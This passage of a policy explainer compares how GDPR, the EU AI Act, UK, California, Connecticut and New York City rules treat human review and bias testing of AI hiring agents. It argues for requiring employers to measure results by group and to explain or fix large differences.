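The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, argue that Eightfold's applicant scores are consumer reports, like credit reports. If so, applicants would be entitled to know about the scores and dispute mistakes in them, whether or not the scores were biased.

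### A person's presence, competence or a measured result

The table compares what the main rules would ask of a company that uses the hiring agent.

| Rule | What it asks of human review | What it asks about bias | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | More than token involvement, or a justification and safeguards | No set test | In force |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent reviewers who can override and stop the agent | Those articles set no pass mark | From December 2027 |
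| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | "Meaningful" involvement, or safeguards | No set test | In force |
| California privacy rules | Understanding, actual review and authority, or notice and other duties | No general test | From January 2027 |
| California civil rights rules | Nothing specific | Testing is optional but counts as evidence | In force |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Nothing specific | Testing is optional but may count as evidence | Partly in force |
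| New York City Local Law 144 | Nothing, but a dominant human role avoids the law | A yearly audit with no pass mark | In force |

Several of these rules give a company a reason to add a reviewer even if the reviewer changes nothing. In New York City, a company that says its recruiters play the main role in its decisions can avoid the one audit that would reveal a selection-rate ratio of 0.72. California's privacy rules require more of the reviewer, but even a recruiter who meets those requirements can miss such a gap.

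Under discrimination law, by contrast, liability doesn't depend on whether a person was involved, so a reviewer's approval is no defence if the results are unlawful. But the law usually applies only after the harm, and someone has to notice the pattern and obtain the data to prove it. A law could address both problems by requiring employers to measure results by group before and during a system's use, and to explain or fix any large difference. New York City's law requires employers to measure results but not to explain or fix differences.
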